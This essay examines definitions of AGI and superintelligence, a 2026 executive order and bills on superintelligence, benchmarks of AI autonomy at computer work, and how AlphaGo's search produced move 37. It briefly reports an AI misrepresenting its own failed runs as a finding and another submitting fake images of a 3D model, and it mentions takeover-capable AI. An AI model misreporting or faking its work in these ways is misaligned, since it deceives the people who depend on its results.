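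The differences between definitions didn't matter much in the early 2000s, when the term AGI came into use. It distinguished a distant, general kind of AI from the programs of the day, each of which did one thing, such as filtering spam or reading zip codes. If AI had then improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, it became far better than people at some things while remaining worse at others, so the best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022.

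Toner advises people who expect a sudden change to name the event that would cause it, such as the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She says those who only mean that AI still has a long way to go can use "superintelligence". She admits that this concept is vague too, but considers it far enough away for the term to be useful, as AGI was twenty years ago.

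That advice works only while "superintelligence" keeps a demanding meaning. Reflection's minimal definition is easier to satisfy than OpenAI's definition of AGI, so for anyone who accepts it, superintelligence could begin about as soon as AGI. One reader told Toner that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already starting to appear. Toner also cites AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that people interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in "massively different ways". The phrase "most cognitive work" is similarly open to interpretation.

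People who study the dangers of AI have had much the same argument about "superintelligence". Some now separate *moderate* superintelligence, which is smarter and more capable than any individual human, from *overwhelming* superintelligence, which is far beyond humanity as a whole. They draw the line there because the two carry different risks. With enough care, people might be able to build the moderate kind and keep control of it, although running it in very large numbers would bring other dangers. The overwhelming kind could out-plan everyone, and any small mismatch between its goals and ours would have extreme results. Those who make the distinction generally expect that building it without solving this problem would kill everybody.

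The argument for a new term is mainly practical. Many systems that people will want to discuss in the next few years are somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, and people will call them superintelligent whatever specialists prefer. A specialist who insists that the word means something much stronger will have to explain this in every conversation. It is easier to give the stronger concept a clumsy name that nobody would use casually. Grant-makers did something similar when they introduced "transformative AI" for AI powerful enough to change society radically, to avoid arguing about what counts as AGI.

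Defenders of the older sense reply that "superintelligence" already has a definition, Bostrom's, and that until recently hardly anyone used the word for a machine that beats most people at a few tasks. By that looser usage, the chess computer Deep Blue was a superintelligence, and perhaps a pocket calculator is too. This objection applies to Reflection, which counted a program that played video games as a narrow superintelligent system. The defenders also suspect that marketing is behind the change, and they see no reason to give up a good word so readily. If finer distinctions are needed, they argue, researchers can invent words for the new cases and keep the original meaning of "superintelligence".

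"Overwhelming" has problems as a replacement. Whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence, so the same system might qualify in one decade and not in the next. An AI might also seize power without being superintelligent in any sense, just as some conquerors seized power without being especially clever. Critics who care mostly about that outcome prefer the clumsy but clear term "takeover-capable AI".

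The defenders are right about the history. But a word keeps a technical meaning only if people keep using it that way, and people outside the field have stopped. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang would hardly have needed to add the number if he could rely on the older sense.

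### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced at the United Nations that the US government would start calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Guide) and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) quickly pointed out that the term already had a meaning. A week later Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which makes the new name official across the executive branch.

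According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the order requires federal agencies to use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. The order defines Super Intelligence using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition does not require any particular level of ability, so it includes simple systems such as spam filters.

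The order's stated reasons describe greater abilities than its definition requires. According to the passages that Giella quotes, today's best systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence, and they help Americans "achieve what was previously impossible" in science, medicine and elsewhere. This achievement resembles Altman's discovery criterion, or perhaps his criterion about the pace of science. The order cites what the best systems have achieved as a reason to rename all systems. If it had made such achievements a condition, the name would apply to a few systems at most.

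A new legal definition may follow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. Only Congress can write it into law.

Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary standards for AI, last revised its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order, but the page still links to an "AI Risk Management Framework". A State Department page calls one programme its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but, by Giella's count, uses "AI" four times further down.

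California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Trump has called people who still use it "the enemy". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted on 1 December that Congress would reserve the new name for frontier language models that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or were close to it. He was defending the older sense of the word, although "close to" loosens it a little.

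### Tests in proposed laws

Bills in Congress use the term "artificial superintelligence" and, unlike the executive order, set conditions for it. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced exactly a year before Trump's order, has the more detailed test. An AI counts if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

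- It can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", pursuing broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that might plausibly let it escape human control, which would pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

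The autonomy condition is stricter than anything in Bostrom's definitions and comes close to Reflection's. The performance condition is lenient, because a system need only match people and the bill does not specify which people. By itself, it describes what most writers would call AGI. The bill therefore relies mostly on the self-modification condition to separate superintelligence from AGI, but that condition is very loosely worded. The system need only "potentially" have a capacity that "could plausibly" defeat oversight. Opposing lawyers in a prosecution could argue that many programs able to write software meet this condition, or that none do.

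The answer would matter little under this bill, which does not ban superintelligence. The bill would require developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to submit it to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Deploying a system without taking part would bring a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would use the definition of superintelligence to decide what to look for and plan for. It would have to draw up options for preventing or managing such a system, including nationalisation.

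The definition would matter much more in a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech at the United Nations. The bill, as they summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

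The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any system capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The disempowerment test is close to what risk researchers mean by overwhelming superintelligence or takeover-capable AI. The performance test is weaker even than moderate superintelligence, since it requires only parity with people, does not require autonomy, and "a broad range" may be less than "most". If "human" means an average adult, a court could reasonably find that chatbots already on sale meet this test.

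A ban worded like the *Statement on Superintelligence* would not cover an autonomous system that did most computer work only as well as a competent employee. The Sanders–Casar performance test would almost certainly cover it, so building what Reflection described in March 2025 would be a crime. The system would probably also meet the Hawley–Blumenthal test's conditions on autonomy and performance, and since computer work includes programming AI systems, it might well be able to modify itself too. Neither proposal mentions discovery, so both would treat the system the same way if it also found methods nobody had considered.

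## Autonomy and most cognitive work on a computer

The automation clause combines requirements, and a system could meet one without the others. It might work for days without direction but only at one kind of task, or attempt every task in an office but need constant correction. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre separates these properties by having the letters of AGI stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks).

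AlphaGo had intelligence and autonomy but no generality, while the first version of ChatGPT had generality but little autonomy. A spam filter can run unattended for years, but it only sorts mail. Aguirre thinks people are so effective, and so unlike ordinary software, because they combine all three properties. He considers this combination dangerous in machines and wants developers of systems that have it to be strictly liable for harm.

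In these terms, the automation clause requires high autonomy, fairly high generality and only moderate competence. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, the chapter that grades AI systems in the essay Keep the Future Human, has no category with this profile. "Expert-competitive" AI does most tasks at expert level but has "significant but limited autonomy", while full AGI does roughly all intellectual tasks autonomously, at or above expert level. As an illustration, Aguirre says full AGI could do any job "predominantly done by computer or over the phone" at least as well as the person who has it. This boundary is close to Reflection's.

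A system can become more autonomous by working longer without help or by making larger decisions, and so far AI companies have allowed much more of the former. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a new model. Reflection's wording probably requires only this kind of autonomy, because an agent that finishes a three-day assignment alone is an autonomous system even if somebody else chose the assignment.

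### Whether the work needs an autonomous agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could reach superintelligent levels of performance without anyone building a general, autonomous agent. He observed that developing AI is a collection of tasks, such as gathering data, designing networks and testing them. Engineers can automate each task as a service, which accepts a request, delivers a result within limited time and resources, and stops. One of these services can develop new ones. As it improves, the collection can expand to cover any task that people want done, a state that Drexler called comprehensive AI services. Such a collection might design drugs better than any human team, even though no part of it pursued its own goals over months or years. Drexler accepted that people could build a general agent but claimed that they would not need one.

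The usual reply is that autonomy is useful for long tasks. Suppose a task has 40 steps and a system gets each step right 98% of the time. Without any checking, it gets all 40 right only about 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). A person who checked every step could catch most of the errors, but at five minutes a check this would take more than three hours. A customer with hundreds of such tasks would rather buy a system that finds and repairs its own mistakes. Somebody also has to divide the task into steps, and divide it again if the plan turns out to be wrong partway through. A person doing this would limit the services to that person's speed, while software doing it would be doing most of what people mean by "agent".

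This is a good argument about what customers will buy, but it refutes less of Drexler's position than it may seem to. Software can coordinate a project without having any aim beyond it, and Drexler was mainly concerned with agents that have such further aims. Reflection's definition is also compatible with his picture. A collection of services that took in whole assignments and returned finished work would satisfy the automation clause, if the collection counts as one "system". It would not satisfy the clause if a person had to commission each piece of work and put the results together.

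### Most of what?

Whether a system does most computer work can depend entirely on whether one counts tasks, hours, wages or occupations. In an imaginary economy, all computer work consists of five jobs, each held by one person working 40 hours a week. An AI system takes over the shorter and more routine tasks and completes them unaided.

| Job | Hourly wage | Tasks a week | Tasks the system does | Hours a person needed for them | Wages for those hours |
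|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | $20 | 200 | 180 | 30 | $600 |
| Bookkeeper | $30 | 100 | 80 | 24 | $720 |
| Marketing manager | $60 | 30 | 18 | 10 | $600 |
| Software developer | $70 | 25 | 15 | 12 | $840 |
| Lawyer | $120 | 20 | 7 | 6 | $720 |
| **Total** | | **375** | **300** | **82 of 200** | **$3,480 of $12,000** |

The system does most of the tasks (80%), but those tasks took up only 41% of the hours and earned only 29% of the wages, because they are the quicker, lower-paid ones. It does more than half of the hours in two out of five occupations, but it doesn't do all of the work in any occupation.

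The mix of jobs also matters. If this economy employed twenty support agents instead of one, the same system would account for 68% of the hours and 55% of the wages. It would then do most of the work whether measured by tasks, hours or wages, even though its abilities had not changed.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do three days of work for every day that its human researchers do. The agents therefore do 75% of the company's research, measured in days of labour, but they make very few of the important decisions, judging by how much OpenAI says it leaves to people.

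That 75% may also include work that nobody would have done before. OpenAI says its researchers now run more experiments. If an agent adds three days of marginal experiments to a researcher's one day of work, the agent's share rises to 75%, even though the researcher does as much work as before. Measuring the share against a fixed list of existing work would avoid this problem, although the list would slowly go out of date. Counting the hours of human labour on such a list probably comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "most of the work".

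### Ability, use and the work left out

People do not always use an AI system for the tasks it can do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Yet their research group, Epoch AI, has only partly automated this step in its daily work, even though its staff study AI for a living and had just measured what the model could do.

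Price is often an obstacle to using AI for computer work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That may be worthwhile for a leading AI company, but it would not be for an accountancy firm. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

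People can also use a system for work it does badly. To save money, a company might hand its customer service to a system that handles complaints poorly. Those complaints should not count towards "most", since the clause makes sense only if the work is adequate.

The words "on a computer" exclude physical work, so progress in robotics does not affect the automation clause. Language models have recently improved fast at physical work too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks on which AI systems control robots. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026, after rising from 17% to 25% in the previous year. Large language models now rank first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real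 robots remain unsolved.

Some jobs involve a computer but depend on somebody being there. A head teacher may spend half the day on email, but parents with a serious complaint want to meet her in person. She may also write a better email because she met the family that morning, which a time sheet dividing her week into computer work and other work would not show.

Legal responsibility is harder to classify because it often attaches to work done entirely on a computer. An auditor signs the accounts, and a lawyer answers to the court for a filing. Software might prepare every page of either document, but a person or a firm still has to accept the liability. Signing takes a few seconds, so it hardly changes a count of work hours. But the need for a signature limits autonomy, because the system cannot complete the assignment until a person approves it, and a careful person will want to read the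 document first.

### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its original method the curve has this form:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

- *P*(success) is the probability that the system completes a task.
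- *t* is the time that a skilled person needs for the task.
- *h* is the system's time horizon.
- *β* is a number that determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the system can run, and the system may finish much sooner than a person would. A 50% success rate would also be poor for an employee. If a system had a horizon of 27 hours and *β* were 0.6 (an invented value), it would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about five and a half hours or less.

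Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's November finding that publicly available models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. This growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the times humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

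METR's chart covers only programming and AI research, and does not measure how many jobs AI could displace (The Star, *How do you measure an AI boom?*, 2026). METR has begun to add tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they now rate the best models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

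Even in AI research, everyday assignments seem much harder for agents than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel to the September post, gives data on the work that the company's staff hand to agents. According to Udinmwen, the agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on this work is about two hours or a little less. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates derived from METR's chart. He concludes that, for the same models at 80% success, those estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. His figures imply that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

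Naam's comparison probably makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are. Colleagues give each other vague requests, and some of the assignments may have been impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. METR also times people who are new to a task, whereas a researcher estimating a task in her own project relies on what she already knows. But most people's work involves vague requests and unstated background, so the shorter horizons are more relevant to the automation clause.

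Epoch tested ordinary office work more directly by giving six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders used the same standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because every piece of that work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models under test.

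In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a narrow sample, but the graders know what good work looks like in their own office.

The Remote Labor Index covers a far wider range of work. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Together the projects were worth more than $144,000, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide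 whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. American export controls cut the evaluation short after 218 projects, but even if the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. Some of the improvement came from having a second agent inspect the first agent's work as a demanding client would and send it back for changes, a setup similar to Drexler's services. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

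These scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which on this trend would probably do considerably better. The index covers freelance projects, which come with a written brief and a clear end, so it omits meetings, office politics and the long-running responsibilities of a salaried job. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* describes a test of such work, in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days, follow an organisation's rules and cope with changing duties. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. However, simulated colleagues are presumably easier to deal with than real ones.

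GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has a design more favorable to models. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their work. Other professionals compared a model's answer with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the tasks. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index successfully completed one project in forty. Newer models have since raised both scores, but the original gap shows how much scores depend on the format. A GDPval task includes the necessary context and requires a single deliverable, so the model does not have to find out what the client wants or manage a project with many parts.

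Kan and colleagues also criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that a benchmark for frontier models should focus on the fields where those models will matter most, and their own benchmark, GDPx, leaves out industries such as government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking the best models, but a test of the automation clause needs to include those industries, because most computer work includes a great deal of work in government and real estate.

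No system of late 2026 meets the automation clause on this evidence. The best ones are general enough, since they will attempt almost any computer task and make useful progress on many. They work with substantial autonomy when the task is well defined and somebody can check the result. They fall short mainly in completing whole assignments competently. Agents failed more than four-fifths of freelance projects in July and did not meet Epoch's employee standard in November. Counting small tasks might give a different answer, as it does in the imaginary economy above, but nobody has made such a count for real computer work. In AI research at OpenAI, agents arguably do most of the work by volume, under human direction. If scores keep rising at the current rate, systems could meet the clause within a year or two.

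### From coding to all other computer work

Reflection planned to satisfy the clause by starting with software. Its argument has these steps:

1. A fully autonomous coding system requires breakthroughs such as advanced reasoning and iterative self-improvement.
2. These breakthroughs "extend naturally" to other kinds of computer work.
3. Once a system can plan, write and refine complex software automatically, similar capabilities will therefore "seamlessly transfer" to other computer tasks.
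4. A superintelligent coding system would therefore provide the blueprint for all other computer work.

The claim about what coding requires is plausible for large projects, where a programmer has to interpret a vague request, make a plan and recover when it fails. But a coding agent can also run its program, see whether it works and try again repeatedly, so it may succeed partly through easy trial and error, which a lawyer drafting a contract does not have. The phrase "iterative self-improvement" could mean either that a system revises its own drafts, which many systems already do, or that it makes itself more capable, which would be a much larger achievement.

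Reflection did not distinguish between two kinds of transfer. A model that learns to program might become better at bookkeeping with no further training, or developers might be able to train a model for bookkeeping the way they trained it for programming. "Seamlessly transfer" suggests the former and "blueprint" the latter. Coding skill could also help because a system that writes programs can use them to operate spreadsheets, databases and email. That gives it access to most computer work, but it still needs to know how to do each task well, such as what makes a good marketing plan.

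Some evidence suggests that ability spreads widely. Language models now beat specialised systems at controlling robots, which is further from programming than any office job. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where much of the work is visual or audio, rose more than sixfold in about eight months. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes each for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

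None of these results isolates the effect of coding, because developers also train their models directly on other kinds of work. Reflection included professional knowledge work in Beam's training, which would hardly be necessary if coding skill transferred seamlessly to other work. A proper test would train only one of two copies of a model to program, then compare both on law, design and management. Without such a test, one can only ask whether performance on other work has kept pace with coding.

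Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately worked on those fields, where a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify. Its later test of office work was consistent with this caution. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

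The ranking of models is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Kan and colleagues place GPT-6.2 Astra first overall across the eleven fields of GDPx, which include law, finance and biology, but describe it as bad at software engineering. But all the leading models program well by 2025 standards, so this result may show only that further improvement in coding adds little elsewhere.

Nobody has yet solved autonomous coding, so Reflection could answer that its prediction remains untested. At OpenAI, according to Udinmwen, agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. But if models are improving at design, office work and robot control while they still fail at difficult programming, then solving coding first is not the only way to make progress on the rest, and perhaps not the main one.

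The "blueprint" version of the argument has better prospects, but it needs a verifier, something that reliably tells a good result from a bad one, as running a program does for code. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges in place of people on the Remote Labor Index. Judges that it had calibrated on older models put the automation rate of GPT-5.5 at nearly three times the true figure, and that of Claude Opus 4.8 at about two and a half times. To judge work fairly, an AI has to open the files in professional software and examine them as a paying client would, and agents are still bad at that kind of work. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, which could only be detected by opening the model itself. A developer who trained an AI using a judge that did not open the model would have rewarded the fake.

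## What happened at move 37

The rules of Go determine who has won, so nobody can fake a win the way GPT-5.5 faked its 3D model. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and Black moves first. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent completely surrounds them, in which case they are captured and removed from the board.

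Territory is easiest to surround in the corners and along the sides, where the edge of the board forms part of the boundary. Players count lines inwards from the nearest edge. A stone on the third line mainly secures territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth line secures less there but has more influence over the centre, which may turn into territory later.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone on the side nearer the centre. The opponent usually extends along the edge and takes territory there, while the attacker builds a wall facing the middle. Players considered this trade fair when the enemy stone was on the third line and the shoulder hit landed on the fourth. A shoulder hit on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth, makes the opponent's strip of territory one line deeper, which conventional teaching held was too much to give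 away.

### The match and the reactions

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds, and White received 7.5 points for moving second. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, recalls expecting an easy victory in what he took for a casual experiment. He lost 4–1. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, kept a diary of the match as DeepMind's chief executive, and it gives these dates and results:

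| Game | Date | Winner | Notable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | AlphaGo | A late invasion of Lee's territory |
| 2 | 10 March | AlphaGo | Move 37 |
| 3 | 12 March | AlphaGo | A complicated fight that Lee started when behind |
| 4 | 13 March | Lee | Move 78 |
| 5 | 15 March | AlphaGo | An apparent mistake by AlphaGo at move 48 |

Near the end of the first hour of game two, AlphaGo, playing Black, had its human assistant place a stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of the program, was watching. He found the move odd at first, then began calling it beautiful. "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move," he told Wired, in a passage reprinted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google's AI play Go* (2016).

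Others thought the move was an error. David Silver, who was in Seoul with the team, recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver* that players were shocked enough to suspect the operator had misplaced the stone. Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the game, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, according to a Go player in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*.

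DeepMind's own staff were also unsure what to make of the move. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Marc Lanctot, a team member who watched from the London office. His colleague Lucas Baker, a strong commentator who also understood the program, was taken aback and paused. He said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. For the next hour or two, the people in the room were unsure how the game would go.

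Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. He had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says in a statement on Google DeepMind's page about the program.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. Reflection's Antonoglou is a co-author. The team kept improving the program until the Seoul match, so some details had probably changed by then.

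A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences. That is far too many to examine. AlphaGo therefore used neural networks to consider fewer moves at each turn and to judge a position without playing it out to the end.

The team began by training a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The network learned to predict the moves humans had played in about 30 million positions, taken from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. The team also trained a much cruder policy that matched the human's move only 24% of the time but could pick a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the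 network.

A copy of the policy network then trained by reinforcement learning, playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day and 1.28 million games, it beat the original network more than 80% of the time.

The value network estimates the result of a game from a single position, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. So the team generated over 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each.

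In each of these games, the human-trained network played the opening moves, the program then made one legal move at random, and the stronger self-play network finished the game. The value network learned from the position just after the random move. The random move was meant to add variety, but it also trained the value network to judge positions that follow a move no sensible person would choose, which may matter for move 37.

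During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. The tree starts from the current position and branches into possible moves, replies and further replies. AlphaGo ran a great many simulations, each of which followed one path down the tree. At every position on the path it picked the move *a* with the highest total of estimated value and exploration bonus:

$$a_t=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s_t,a)+c\,P(s_t,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s_t,b)}}{1+N(s_t,a)}\,\right]$$

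- *s* with *t* attached is the position that the simulation has reached at step *t*.
- *Q* is the move's estimated value, the average result of all simulations that have gone through it.
- *P* is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gives it before any search.
- *N* is the number of times simulations have tried the move, and the sum under the root is the total for all moves from that position.
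- *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The team used 5.

The bonus is proportional to the prior and shrinks as the program visits the move more often. The program therefore follows the policy network's suggestions early in the search and later relies more on how the moves have turned out.

When a simulation reached the end of the stored tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways. The value network gave an estimate, and the fast policy finished the game for both sides, which is called a rollout. AlphaGo averaged the estimate with the rollout's result and used the average to update *Q* for every move along the path. When time ran out, it played the move with the most visits.

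The search made the program much stronger. The policy network without search was rated 1,517, and the complete program on one machine was rated 2,890, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games.

The prior *P* came from the network that imitated people, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. AlphaGo played better that way, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one, according to Silver and colleagues. AlphaGo therefore began every search with the moves a human would be likely to consider. Chris Maddison, another member of the team, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the search could override this human-like bias when it found moves with better outcomes.

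### How a search can adopt a very unlikely move

An example shows how this can happen, using invented numbers except for *c* = 5. Suppose the program has only two possible moves. The conventional move has a prior of 0.5, and simulations through it average 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. The surprising move has a prior of 0.0001, and simulations through it would average 0.16, or a 58% chance. The program has no estimate of that average until it tries the move, so in this example it starts by giving both moves the same value.

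| Simulations so far | Visits: conventional | Visits: surprising | Total for conventional | Total for surprising | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.248 = 0.348 | 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 | Conventional |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0.10 + 0.03535 = 0.13535 | 0.10 + 0.03536 = 0.13536 | Surprising |
| 5,001 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.10 + 0.035 = 0.135 | 0.16 + 0.018 = 0.178 | Surprising |
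| 10,001 | 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.10 + 0.050 = 0.150 | 0.16 + 0.000 = 0.160 | Surprising |

The program runs 5,000 simulations before it tries the surprising move, because the conventional move's prior is 5,000 times as large. It then keeps choosing the surprising move because that move's value is higher, even though its bonus almost disappears. By simulation 10,001 the surprising move has the most visits, so the program would play it if the search stopped there. The conventional move's bonus slowly grows while the program isn't choosing it, and it gets some more visits later, but after 100,000 simulations the surprising move would have about 87% of the total.

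The wait depends heavily on the starting value assumed for untried moves. Silver and colleagues don't explain what value their program gave to a move with no visits, as lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, point out. If an untried move started at zero, meaning an even game, the first visit in this example would come after about 49,500 simulations. If it started as a certain loss, the wait would be nearly five million simulations. The distributed version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, so tens of thousands of simulations would probably have taken it seconds.

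Search lets the program consider an unlikely move, but the move still needs a good evaluation once the program examines it. In the example, the program would have returned immediately to the conventional move if the value had been 0.05 instead of 0.16. The favourable evaluation of move 37 must therefore have come from the value network and the rollouts, since the prior gave the move a low probability.

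### What "one in ten thousand" measures

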